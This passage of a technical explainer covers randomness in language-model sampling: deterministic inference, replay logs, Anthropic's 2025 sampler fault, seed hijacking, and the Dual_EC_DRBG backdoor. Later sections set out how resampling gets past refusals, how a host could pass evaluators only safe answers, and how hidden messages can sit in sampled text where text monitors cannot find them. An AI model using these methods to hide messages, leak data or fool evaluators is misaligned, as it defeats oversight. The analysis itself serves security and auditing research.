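| vLLM, default | FlashAttention 3 | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, default | FlashAttention 3 | 269 | 130 |
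| SGLang, deterministic | FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic | Triton | 402 | 338 |
| Vosti | Triton | 784 | 784 |

The modes worked well on Llama, with one exception, and poorly on Gemma 3. vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3, so a host that needs exact replay should check that its model is on the list. A mismatch in the last bit rarely changes a token, and many of these runs would have produced the same text. The result for SGLang's Triton routines on Llama still matters to auditors, because nearly all the mismatches were between reading and writing, and the quickest way to check a finished answer is to have the model read it.

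Vosti, the team's own program, has computer-checked proofs that none of these variations changes the scores, as long as the model, hardware and configuration stay the same. It runs on a single chip and is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang. It also doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, so it can't run many of the largest open models.

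Zhao and colleagues write the promise that a host would ideally make as an equation. In simplified form, let $A(q,s,L)$ be the answer to prompt $q$ with seed $s$ under server conditions $L$, which cover the other requests, the request's place in the batch and the order in which requests arrive. The host promises that

$$A(q,s,L_1)=A(q,s,L_2)$$

whatever the two sets of conditions are. The random numbers have to satisfy this too. If a generator belonged to a place in the batch instead of to a request, a request that moved to another place would start receiving someone else's numbers.

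Lost speed is the main reason hosts don't promise reproducible outputs to everyone. Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode could cut throughput by as much as 74% on large models. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once on SGLang and got 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use slower routines, and throughput fell to 415 tokens per second.

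Both teams have found faster methods, which work because most ordinary routines give a request the same result anywhere in a batch if the batch size stays the same. Zhao and colleagues' CoRun reads each prompt on its own, then fills every batch to the same size with dummy entries. It produced between 15% and 324% more output than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it wastes a lot of work when few customers are using the server. Gond and colleagues' LLM-42 writes quickly with the ordinary routines, rechecks the tokens in groups of a fixed size, and goes back if one has changed. More than half of requests never had to go back, and only requests that require a deterministic answer need the check. This would suit an insurer that wants to be able to replay its answers about coverage but not its greetings.

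### What a replayable record must hold

A record is complete if someone else could use it to run the same calculation. The sizes in the table are rough estimates that assume four bytes per token.

| What to keep | Why it matters | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version of the weights | An updated model computes different probabilities | A few bytes for the name; about 470 GB for the weights of a 235-billion-parameter model |
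| Full input, including hidden instructions, earlier messages and retrieved documents | Every token can affect the probabilities | 800 kB for 200,000 tokens |
| Temperature, top-k and top-p, the order in which they apply, and any watermark key | They change the odds or the random numbers | Under 1 kB |
| Seed and position in the random sequence | They determine each draw | About 16 bytes |
| Software version, chip type and number, and batch size or deterministic mode | They affect rounding | Under 1 kB |
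| Results from outside tools | The model reads them as input | From a few bytes to many megabytes |

An investigator can easily overlook the generator's position in its sequence of random numbers. llama.cpp skips the random number when only one token is left to choose from, so the hundredth token may not use the hundredth number. If several requests share a generator, the numbers one request receives also depend on the requests before it. vLLM's general seed is 0 unless the host changes it, but an investigator can't reproduce an answer from the seed without knowing how far along the sequence the server was. If the host kept no record of the seed, an investigator can sometimes recover a short one from the text.

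Storing the random numbers can take far more space than storing a seed. With inverse transform sampling, a 1,000-token answer needs 1,000 numbers, or about 4 kB. With the Gumbel-max trick and 100,000 candidates for each token, the same answer needs 100 million numbers, or about 400 MB. A host that used hardware randomness for every draw would have to store all of these numbers. It makes more sense to use hardware randomness once, to choose a seed, and then store the seed.

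The old weights and a working copy of the old software and hardware are the expensive things to keep, but the host needs only one set per version rather than one per answer. A company that retires a model and deletes its weights can no longer replay anything the model wrote, however good its logs are.

Privacy is harder to deal with, because the full input contains whatever customers typed. The seed alone contains no information about them, but a host that deletes an answer and keeps the seed, prompt and model can still regenerate it. As a compromise, the insurer could keep the conversation while the host keeps the seed and a hash of the input, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Neither could then replay an answer without the other. The insurer would still have to keep the conversation for as long as customers can complain, which may be years.

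Saved records are useful after an incident only if people can find what they need in them. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) describes a test with 44 records from AI agents that developed trading strategies. When the files were organised by stage and linked to one another, an AI auditor found all the evidence it was asked for, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. When the same files were in no particular order, it found 43% of the evidence, and none of the decisions could be replayed.

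### Agents and a world that has moved on

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by searching a database or issuing a refund, and uses the result to choose its next step. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a made-up example of a customer-support agent that looks up the order with a probability of 0.637, passes the case to a human with 0.202, asks a question with 0.142 and denies the request with 0.019. With inverse transform sampling, a random number of 0.63 leads to a look-up and 0.65 sends the case to a human, and from then on the two runs read different information.

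Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed can't keep a web page or a database row from changing. If an agent looked up an account balance in March and an investigator reruns the agent in June, the model reads a different number and may well do something else. Some actions also can't be repeated safely. Rerunning an agent that issued a refund could pay the customer twice.

Engineers record each tool's result and return the recorded result during the rerun. Many also record the model's responses. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each response under a hash of the whole request. When the same request recurs, the software returns the stored response without calling the model. *Chronicle* (2026) reports that this reproduced six recorded failures identically in 20 repetitions each.

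Both papers call this replay, but playback is a better word, since the model doesn't run. Playback can show what the surrounding software did with a response. It can't confirm that the model produced the response, because it only repeats what was recorded. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, states that "a log anyone can edit is not evidence." If someone had edited the log to add a refund that the agent never ordered, playback would repeat the edit 20 times.

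Chronicle can also run new code at chosen steps and use the recording for the others, which lets a developer test a repair against the original incident. This works as long as the repaired agent makes the same requests. If it looks up a different account, the recording won't contain the result, and the developer needs a saved copy of the database or a simulation of it.

Ordinary logs often don't record enough for any of this. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes such gaps in its own logs. The test software rewrote the logs in cases where the agent's decision varied between runs, and left the lists of tool results empty, which removed evidence from the most interesting cases. When the software couldn't find a decision in the model's text, it filled in a default such as "investigate", and the simplified records didn't distinguish these defaults from real decisions.

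### How many reruns are enough

The insurer can estimate how often the mistake happens without the original random numbers. It would ask the chatbot the flood question many times, with new random numbers each time, and count the wrong answers. It should count every answer that promises flood cover, not only those that repeat the original wording.

Suppose it gets $n$ answers and none is wrong. If the true error rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the probability of this is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

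$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

The last step works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. So if $n$ runs are all clean, the error rate is probably below $3/n$. After a hundred clean runs, the error rate could still be 3%, or 300 wrong answers for every 10,000 customers who ask. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand, the insurer needs 2,995 clean runs.

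A smaller test can easily miss a rare mistake. If the chatbot gets the flood question wrong once in a thousand times, 100 reruns have less than a 10% chance of catching the mistake, and 1,000 have a 63% chance. Measuring the rate takes even more reruns. After $k$ mistakes, the relative uncertainty is about $1/\sqrt k$, so the insurer would need about 25 mistakes, or about 25,000 reruns, to know the rate to within roughly 20%.

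These figures all assume that each run is an independent draw, but several features of real systems break that assumption. In SGLang's deterministic mode, someone who sends the question 3,000 times without a seed should get the answer for seed 42 each time, which amounts to a single sample. A watermark with a single fixed key can have much the same effect, as it did in the trivia test. The investigator therefore has to vary the seed and either turn the watermark off or vary its key.

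Reruns can also miss a fault that affects only one type of chip. If they run on another type, they will never show the fault, however many there are. The $3/n$ rule then gives a correct limit for the servers used in the reruns, but not for those that produced the original output.

### Claude's missing tokens in 2025

Anthropic ran into most of these problems in August and September 2025, when users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. InfoQ (2025) reports that three separate faults had overlapped. In its worst hour, a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A badly configured group of servers corrupted some of the output of three models. A fault in the sampler sometimes removed the most likely tokens before the draw.

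According to a summary of Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the sampler went wrong on Google's TPU chips because two steps of the calculation used different precision. The steps could identify different tokens as the most likely, and the top token sometimes dropped out. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025, its engineers corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which exposed another fault, a compiler error in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens.

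The new code went live on August 25. Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Claude Opus 3 on September 12. As a precaution, it also reversed the change for Sonnet 4, although its engineers had never been able to reproduce the fault there. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, lists it as resolved on September 17.

The diagnosis took so long partly because the faults overlapped. Each caused different symptoms on different platforms and at different rates, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, quotes two more reasons from the company's account. Anthropic's usual evaluations hadn't detected the decline, and its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations users were complaining about.

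Seed records would have helped with the sampler fault, as the weather example shows. If "sunny" drops out, the other three words scale up to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a random number of 0.31 produces "cloudy". That looks normal to a reader, and also to an engineer who recomputes the correct probabilities, because "cloudy" had a 30% chance. If she also has the random number, she can see that 0.31 lies well inside the stretch for "sunny", so the sampler must have malfunctioned. Rounding moves the boundaries too little to explain the error.

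If the fault affects one draw in a hundred and the top token always has a 50% chance, the top token appears 49.5% of the time. An engineer without the random numbers would need about 90,000 tokens before the shortfall reached three standard deviations, while an engineer who had them could see the fault directly in about one token in 200. The random numbers help less when the missing token was almost certain, because a very unlikely token in its place looks suspicious even without them.

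Seeds alone wouldn't have been enough to investigate the whole incident. Engineers needed a record of which server had handled each request to trace the routing error, and they couldn't have replayed conversations they weren't allowed to read. Anthropic could have avoided that privacy restriction by regularly sending its own test prompts to its live servers, logging the random numbers, and comparing each draw with one from a trusted copy of the sampler. This might have caught the fault within days.

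A second wave of complaints in 2026 had a different cause. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in Claude Code and two related products, and reports that the service that runs the models was unaffected. An investigator could have replayed every random draw perfectly and still needed a record of what the products did before and after each call to the model.

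## Predictable, biased and selected draws

Anthropic's sampler fault was an accidental error in the code that uses the random numbers. The numbers themselves can also go wrong, by accident or because someone wants a particular result. The table shows four ways this can happen in the weather example, where 0.62 gives "cloudy" and anything above 0.95 gives "windy".

| Failure | Example | Who could cause or exploit it |
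|---|---|---|
| Predicted | Someone knows in advance that the next number is 0.62 | The host; a deployer who sent the seed and can run the same model; an outsider, if the seed is easy to guess |
| Biased | Numbers above 0.95 never come up, so "windy" never appears | The host, or whoever supplies its software or chips |
| Replaced | Someone swaps 0.62 for 0.97 to get "windy" | The host, or a supplier or intruder who controls the sampler |
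| Selected | The numbers are honest, but someone draws again until "windy" appears | The host, the deployer, the user or an auditor |

A developer that doesn't run its own model can predict, bias or replace the numbers only through code it supplies to the host.

### Predictable numbers

A predictable number does harm only if someone can act on the prediction. The customer-support agent in the previous section passes a case to a human when the random number falls between 0.637 and 0.839. A customer who knew the upcoming numbers could wait to send her complaint until the next one fell in that range.

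Weak seeds make such predictions easier. The best evidence comes from image generators, which turn a seed into random noise and the noise into a picture. In *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025) found that the reference code for Stable Diffusion 3.5 chose from only 100,000 seeds. Other popular programs used PyTorch's CPU generator, a Mersenne Twister that uses only the last 32 bits of the seed. The researchers could find the seed for about 95% of the images they studied from the sharing site CivitAI by trying every possibility, which took 140 minutes per image. Knowing the seed made it easier to reconstruct an image's secret prompt.

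If a program picks a new seed for every picture, recovering one seed doesn't help predict the next. A server that continues one random sequence from request to request is easier to predict. If it keeps vLLM's default seed of 0, anyone can look up where the sequence starts. (The host can't leave the seed unset, because separate parts of the program sometimes have to draw the same tokens.) To predict an answer, an outsider would also need the same model and hardware and a record of every request since the server started. Getting that record is hard for a busy public service but may be feasible for a quiet test server.

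A cryptographic generator with a long random seed prevents this, unless its designer built in a way around the protection. The best-known suspect is Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator that the US standards agency NIST approved in 2006 after the National Security Agency (NSA) had pushed for it. The generator uses two public constants, $P$ and $Q$, which are points on an elliptic curve, and a secret number $s$. At each step it computes its output from $sQ$ and its next secret number from $sP$. If whoever picked the constants knows a number $e$ for which $P=eQ$, she can calculate

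$$e\,(sQ)=s\,(eQ)=sP$$

This turns an output into the next secret number, and she can then compute every later output. The generator cuts a few bits off each output, but she can guess them. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson demonstrated this with constants they had chosen, using 32 bytes of output. They couldn't show that the NSA knew $e$ for the official constants, since only the people who chose those constants could know whether it did. The security company RSA had already made the generator the default in one of its products. NIST dropped it in 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm the back door.

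### Biased noise and false safety certificates

*Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2024) cites Dual_EC_DRBG as proof that attacks on random number generators happen. It also presents its own attack, which makes an image classifier look more reliable than it is by changing only the random numbers in a test called randomised smoothing.

The test adds random noise to a picture thousands of times and counts the labels that the classifier gives. If the most common label has a share $p_A$ and the runner-up has $p_B$, the test certifies that no change to the picture smaller than a radius $R$ will change the result:

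$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. At $\sigma=0.25$, the radius is about 0.32 for shares of 90% and 10%, and about 0.58 for shares of 99% and 1%. Noise that confuses the classifier less often than it should can therefore nearly double the certified radius.

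Dahiya and colleagues altered the generator in NumPy, a standard Python library for numerical work, and ran the test on 500 small photographs with 10,000 noisy copies of each. One alteration turned negative noise values positive, and another bunched the values around zero. A third pushed values away from zero and had much less effect. The table shows the strongest and mildest versions of the first two. The last column gives the results of a NIST test of whether ones and zeros are equally common. A good generator should pass at least 980 times out of 1,000.

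| Alteration | Images with a radius at least 1.5 times too large | Largest exaggeration | NIST frequency tests passed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All noise positive | 28% | 81 times | 0 |
| Some noise made positive | 9% | 18 times | 299 |
| Strong bunching | 26% | 41 times | 0 |
| Mild bunching | 7% | 6 times | 309 |

An exaggerated radius is dangerous because it leads the user to ignore changes that could fool the classifier. Earlier research cited in the paper found that attacks succeed 17% of the time when the attacker can change the input by up to 1.5 times the true radius, and 53% of the time when the limit is twice the true radius.

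The paper's summary puts the 81-fold error next to the claim that NIST's tests fail to detect the attack, but both need qualifying. The 81-fold error was the largest for any single image and came from the crudest alteration. The tests in the table used a million bits each and caught every version. The tests fail at NIST's recommended minimum of 100 bits because the bias is smaller than chance variation in so short a sample. If all the noise is positive, one bit in every 64 is always zero. This removes 0.8 ones from 100 bits on average, while chance typically moves the count by 5. In a million bits it removes about 7,800 ones, while chance typically moves the count by 500. The paper rightly recommends longer tests, but running the full NIST set takes hours, so a host can't do it continuously.

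A biased generator in a language model's sampler would work like a hidden temperature setting, changing the odds of some words without changing the model. This has happened by accident in vLLM, where tianyu-z (2026) found that the sampler could lose very rare tokens. The maintainers accepted the developer's code change, *Fix FP64 Gumbel precision coverage*, in June 2026. In the alarm-clock picture from the first section, a rare token wins only if its clock rings almost immediately. The sampler's standard number format couldn't represent times below about 0.00000006, so the clocks of the rarest tokens never rang early enough.

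The developer tested this with 262,144 tokens that each had a probability of roughly one in 800 million. Together they should have been chosen in about 33 of 100,000 draws. They were never chosen with the standard number format, and were chosen 32 times with a more precise one. The effect on an ordinary answer is tiny, and vLLM still uses the standard format, which is faster, unless the host asks for the more precise one. But when an evaluator samples a model millions of times to look for extremely rare behaviour, the sampler may make some of that behaviour impossible.

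### Seed Hijacking

Replacing a number gives more control than biasing the source, because it decides one particular token. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on language models. The paper assumes that the attacker has already got malicious code into the host's software, for example through a library the host installs. That code can access the running program's memory and read the final probabilities before each draw.

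The main experiment used GPT-2, a small, old model, with 20 prompts, nine combinations of temperature and top-p, and three seeds. A trial succeeded only if every token of the attacker's chosen text appeared. Of the 540 trials, 538 succeeded. In the other two, a token's probability was below one in ten million, so the range of random numbers that would select it was too narrow for the computer's number format. The team then ran 180 trials on each of four newer models with up to 7 billion parameters, two trained to follow instructions and two trained to reason. All 720 succeeded, and the team concluded that alignment training offers no defence.

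These success rates mainly show that the attack code works, and they show little about the models. Anyone who can set the random number can pick any token whose stretch is wide enough, just as 0.97 always gives "windy". The conclusion about alignment is also too strong. The team targeted only tokens with a non-negligible probability, but alignment training can make a harmful continuation so unlikely that top-p removes it. With top-p at 0.9, for example, "windy" has no stretch, so no random number can produce it. An attacker might still reach a harmful text through a series of plausible words, but the trials don't measure how often.

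It's also unclear why an attacker with this much access would replace the random number when she could overwrite the token itself. The paper argues that monitoring won't detect the replacement because it leaves the weights, prompt and probabilities untouched, but so does overwriting "cloudy" with "windy" after the draw. Replacing the number is harder to detect only if the host logs its random numbers. The log would then show 0.97 next to "windy", which is consistent with that token, whereas after an overwrite it would show 0.62, which isn't. This advantage is small, because an auditor who recomputes the numbers from an agreed seed would catch both methods, and an attacker inside the program might be able to falsify the log anyway.

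The paper also lists perplexity monitoring, which flags surprising text, as a defence the attack evades, but reports no experiment with such a monitor. Forced text can be very surprising even if nobody has changed the probabilities. Twenty draws from the weather distribution normally carry about 33 bits of surprise, while "windy" twenty times in a row carries 86. The attack is harder to spot when a single plausible token decides something important. If someone forces the customer-support agent to pass one case to a human, which it does a fifth of the time anyway, neither the text nor the probabilities will look odd.

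### Whether vLLM uses the Mersenne Twister

You et al. write that PyTorch, Transformers, vLLM and another server program all use the Mersenne Twister by default. This matters to their argument because that generator is predictable from its raw outputs. The claim is wrong for graphics chips, where most large models run. According to PyTorch's *Generator*, PyTorch's built-in random routines use Philox on Nvidia chips. On those chips, vLLM uses either PyTorch's generator or the sampling library FlashInfer, which also uses Philox.

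The claim is partly right for ordinary processors. PyTorch uses the Mersenne Twister on them, as the research on image generators found, but vLLM uses it only to draw a new seed for each token, then computes the noise with another algorithm, SplitMix64.

The mistake doesn't affect the experiments, because the attack code controlled the random module directly and could return any number. It does weaken the suggestion that an attacker could work by observation alone. Someone who only reads the text doesn't see raw outputs anyway. From the word "cloudy", she can infer only that the number was between 0.5 and 0.8.

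### Whether hardware randomness would help

As a defence, You and colleagues propose a card that generates random numbers by measuring quantum noise in light. They stored 50 million of its numbers in a file, and the sampler read one for each token. The attack succeeded in all 100 trials without the card and in none with it. The median time per token rose by 0.6%, but the 95th percentile rose by 59.4%. The team attributes this to delays in reading the file and expects a different memory setting to remove them.

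The result shows that an attack on one source of random numbers fails when the sampler switches to another. An ordinary generator outside the attacker's reach should have worked as well as the quantum one.

The card doesn't help if the attacker can also change the code that reads it, because she can discard its number and return her own. The paper makes the same argument against cryptographic generators, that a compromised module returns the attacker's values however strong the algorithm is. It defends the card on the grounds that separate hardware is harder to tamper with. That protects the numbers until they leave the card. In the experiment, they were then stored in a file on the server, and the sampler read them through the same kind of software that the attacker is supposed to have compromised. The paper suggests running statistical tests on the card's output, but these wouldn't catch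 a swap that happens later, or one forced draw among millions.

The low overhead also depends on using one number per token. The Gumbel-max trick uses one number per candidate, so with 100,000 candidates the file of 50 million numbers would last for 500 tokens. The card produces 600 million bits a second, which at 32 bits per number is enough for fewer than 200 tokens a second. A host using vLLM would have to use the card to choose seeds instead of supplying every number.

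That would also be better for auditing, because an auditor can recompute the numbers from a stored seed. If the card supplied every number, she couldn't check whether a 0.97 in the log came from it. Dahiya and colleagues similarly note that hardware randomness makes it difficult to check whether a program is behaving as it should. Using hardware randomness for every draw could therefore make the numbers harder to predict but tampering easier to hide.

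### Trying again until the answer suits

Selection needs no access to the random source. If an event has probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance that it happens at least once in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

"Windy" has a probability of 0.05, so someone who wants it has a 64% chance of getting it within 20 tries and a 90% chance within 45. Each draw is unbiased, the generator passes any statistical test, and the answer the person keeps can be reproduced exactly from its seed.

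Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time. A user who tries up to 100 times by pressing "regenerate" has a 63% chance of getting an answer that complies, and 300 tries raise the chance to 95%. If the refusal rate is 99.99%, she needs about 30,000 tries for the same 95% chance. That is too many to do by hand, but a script could do it if the host sets no limits. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many tries a user gets.

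Selection also affects what a screenshot proves. If the insurer's chatbot wrongly promises flood cover once in a thousand answers, a customer with a script would need about 1,000 tries on average to get the promise. Her screenshot would be genuine, and it would look the same as one from a customer who asked once and was unlucky. The insurer could tell the two customers apart by checking its logs for how many requests each made. It shouldn't assume that everyone with such a screenshot used a script, because if 10,000 customers each ask once, about ten of them will get the wrong answer.

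Hosts can use the same arithmetic to make a model look safer. Suppose each answer a model generates has an independent 5% chance of being unsafe, and the host secretly generates up to three answers to each of an evaluator's prompts and sends the first safe one. The evaluator sees an unsafe answer only if all three are unsafe, which has a probability of $0.05^3$, or one in 8,000. In a test with 1,000 prompts, she would expect about 50 unsafe answers without this selection, but will probably see none. The host needs only about 5% more computing, because it generates a second answer only when the first is unsafe.

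Redrawing works less well if the host's filter misses some unsafe answers, or if the risk is concentrated in a few prompts. If 5% of the prompts always produce an unsafe answer and the rest never do, redrawing does not help.

Showing only selected outputs can also exaggerate a model's abilities. A model that solves a programming task 20% of the time has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries, and a host that can run the code can find a successful try to show. Choosing the best of several whole test runs also raises the reported score. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, its score varies by about 1.4 percentage points from run to run, and the best of 100 runs will typically be between 73% and 74%.

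Generating several answers and choosing the best is a legitimate way to run a product. It misleads an evaluator only if customers' answers aren't chosen the same way. Evaluators can also mislead people, for instance by drawing 1,000 answers and publishing the worst one without mentioning the other 999. A host can also redraw until an answer carries a hidden message.

Publishing the seed afterwards doesn't reveal how many other seeds the host tried. Someone who doesn't benefit from the result has to fix the seed before anyone sees the answers. The evaluator could choose it, but she would still need a way to check that the host used it.

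## Hidden messages in random choices

Someone who controls the random draws can also use them to send a message. Suppose an engineer at the insurer's cloud company wants to leak a customer's account number. She alters the sampler so that the account number determines which of several natural wordings the chatbot uses. An accomplice then asks the chatbot an ordinary question about home insurance and uses a secret key he shares with the engineer to recover the number from the answer. The chatbot still answers the question well, so the insurer finds nothing wrong.

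Hiding messages in a model's random choices creates a covert channel, a way to pass information through something that has another purpose. Steganography is the craft of sending messages so that nobody else notices them. Encryption hides a message's content but not the fact that someone sent it, which is a problem for people whose government treats encryption itself as suspicious. In *Meteor*, Kaptchuk, Jois and colleagues (2021) designed a way for such people to hide messages in a language model's text.

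The idea of hiding messages in arbitrary choices is older than language models. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, traces it to plans for verifying a nuclear test ban. Monitoring stations would send out encrypted readings, and the host country would get a key to check that the messages contained nothing else. Simmons imagined a code with two encrypted forms for every message. Both forms decrypt to the same readings, so the host country would notice nothing, but the receiver would learn one extra bit from which form arrived. He called this a subliminal channel. Digital signatures can hide much more information because the signer picks a random number for each signature. Simmons showed that in two signature schemes, the signer could replace that number with a secret message and send as much information covertly as openly.

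A text watermark also replaces the random numbers, but it shows only whether someone with the key drew these words, and its existence is usually not secret. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, uses this second difference to separate watermarking from steganography. Everyone may know about a copyright mark, and the opponent tries to remove it, whereas in steganography the opponent tries to find out whether anything is hidden. The account numbers that CertMark can put into a watermark are a public label if the company announces them and a covert channel if it doesn't.

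### Why the text still looks normal

A well-encrypted message looks like random bits to anyone without the key. A sampler uses random bits to choose a model's words, so the message can supply those bits without changing how often each word comes up.

In the weather example, "sunny" covers the lower half of the line from 0 to 1, and the other three words share the upper half. Suppose the sampler picks its number from the lower half when the next bit of the encrypted message is 0, and from the upper half when the bit is 1. The table shows the resulting probabilities.

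| | sunny | cloudy | rainy | windy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bit is 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden bit is 1 | 0% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Average of the two | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |

Zeros and ones are equally common in an encrypted message, so on average the word choices follow the model's own distribution exactly. A receiver with the same model reads "sunny" as 0 and any other word as 1, while a reader without the key sees an ordinary forecast.

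The sampler must use fresh bits for each token. Kaptchuk and colleagues point out that a token sometimes encodes no bits of the message, and a naive sampler would then reuse the same bits to choose the next token. This would link the two choices, and a censor with enough text could detect the link. Their method avoids this by masking the message with new pseudorandom bits for each token.

### What it means for a hidden message to be secure

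Cachin treats the question as a statistical test. A warden reads a text and has to decide whether it is ordinary or contains a message. Let $P_C(x)$ be the probability of text $x$ when nobody is hiding anything, and $P_S(x)$ its probability when someone is. Cachin measures the difference by the relative entropy:

$$D(P_C\,\|\,P_S)=\sum_x P_C(x)\log_2\frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

If this is zero, the two distributions are identical and the scheme is perfectly secure, since the warden can do no better than guess. If it equals $\varepsilon$, a warden who never accuses an innocent writer must miss at least a share $2^{-\varepsilon}$ of the hidden messages, which is 93% for $\varepsilon=0.1$. But small distortions add up to a total of 10 over 100 independent texts, and the minimum share missed then falls to about one in a thousand.

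Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, use a definition that allows for limited computing power. The warden $W$ knows the method but not the key, may choose the hidden messages, and may collect as many ordinary samples as she has time for. The scheme is secure if, for every warden who can do only a feasible amount of computing,

$$\big|\Pr[W(\text{hidden})=1]-\Pr[W(\text{ordinary})=1]\big|$$

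is negligible, where 1 means that she raises the alarm. Christ, Gunn and Zamir later set much the same standard for undetectable watermarks. Hopper and colleagues also proved that secure steganography exists if and only if one-way functions do, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Modern encryption rests on the same assumption, so anyone who trusts encryption should expect covert channels to be possible too.

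Both definitions compare the text with what the warden regards as ordinary, and Cachin warns that the theory can fail at this step. An encrypted message would be perfectly hidden if inmates ordinarily mailed each other random digits, but no prison warden would allow that. Nobody can write down the distribution of ordinary human letters, but for a chatbot the model's probabilities are the distribution, and readers expect its text to come from a model. Cachin's warning therefore applies much less to the insurer's chatbot than to a prisoner's letter.

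### What Meteor, Discop and minimum-entropy coupling proved

Kaptchuk and colleagues proved that no feasible computation can distinguish Meteor's text from ordinary output of the same model, even if the censor has the model. Meteor also adapts to the entropy of each token. All numbers from 0.95 to 1 begin with the same four binary digits, so "windy" encodes four bits of the message, while "sunny" encodes only one. The weather example averages 1.3 bits per token.

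Discop, which Ding and colleagues published in 2023, hides messages without changing the model's probabilities. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) explains its principle. Sender and receiver share a random number, say 0.62, and a second number lies half a unit away, at 0.12. The hidden bit decides which of the two the sampler uses. In this example, the numbers select "cloudy" and "sunny", so the word reveals the bit. If both numbers select the same word, the token carries no information, which happens often when one word is very likely. When one word has a probability of 98%, the two numbers select different words only 4% of the time, so the basic method carries 0.04 bits per token, although the entropy of the model's distribution is at least 0.14 bits.

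Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) proved in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* that a method is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling of the encrypted message and the text. A coupling is a joint distribution of two things that leaves the distribution of each unchanged. The table above shows one between a hidden bit and a weather word.

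Their second theorem identifies the couplings that carry the most information. If $M$ is the encrypted message and $S$ the text, the text reveals

$$I(M;S)=H(M)+H(S)-H(M,S)$$

bits of the message, where $H(M,S)$ is the entropy of the two taken together. Perfect security fixes $H(S)$, so the best coupling is the one with the lowest joint entropy. In the table, the bit has an entropy of 1 and the word 1.65. The word determines the bit, so their joint entropy is also 1.65, and the text reveals the whole bit. If the sampler ignored the message, the joint entropy would be 2.65 and the text would reveal nothing.

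Finding the best coupling exactly is too hard for large problems, but fast approximations come within one bit of the lowest joint entropy. The team tested one approximation on text, speech and image models, using random 80-bit messages. The measured difference from ordinary output was no larger than the computer's rounding error, while Meteor's was many orders of magnitude larger. Yan and Murawaki (2026) also write that Meteor distorts the distribution in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*. These results don't show that Meteor is easy to detect in practice, because a measurable distortion can still be too small for any realistic censor to exploit.

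The proofs imply that if the method is perfectly secure, someone monitoring a hosted model cannot uncover the hidden message by analyzing the finished text, however much of it they collect. They have to examine how the sampler chose the words.

### Entropy limits the size of the message

A text can't reveal more about a message than the amount of choice in the text itself. At 1.65 bits per token, 500 tokens can carry at most about

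$$500\times1.65=825\text{ bits}$$

or roughly 100 characters of plain text. That is a sentence or two, but it's also room for three 256-bit encryption keys. A service that writes a million such answers could leak about 100 megabytes.

*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) proved that, for a broad class of sources, hidden messages can come as close to the entropy limit as one likes if the text is long enough. Practical methods now come close to it too. Yan and Murawaki's method treats the whole message as one large number and narrows its possible range with every token, carrying over whatever one token leaves unsettled to the next. In their tests, it used about 100% of the available entropy and hid up to 1,555 bits per second with GPT-2.

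Predictable words, such as "Obama" after "The 44th U.S. president was Barack", can carry almost none of a hidden message. Kaptchuk and colleagues plotted the entropy of GPT-2's next token and found that it varied widely and sometimes dropped close to zero.

### Sending bits by asking again

A sender who can't control the random numbers can still send a few hidden bits by discarding answers. She and the receiver agree on a keyed function that turns any text into $k$ bits. She then requests new answers until one gives the bits she wants. Each answer has a $2^{-k}$ chance of matching, so this takes $2^k$ tries on average, or about 1,000 for ten bits and a million for twenty.

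A cleverer way of choosing can't beat this rate by much. Picking one of $N$ answers conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits, so picking one of ten conveys at most about 3.3 bits.

Spreading the message over several short texts takes far less computing. Hiding eight bits in a single answer takes 256 tries on average, while hiding one bit in each of eight answers takes only 16 in total. Hopper and colleagues' method hides one bit at a time and needs about two evaluations of the keyed function per bit, according to *Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees* (2009). A host that can reject single sentences can do the same within one answer. Hiding one bit in each of twenty sentences takes about 40 sentence drafts, or twice the usual computing.

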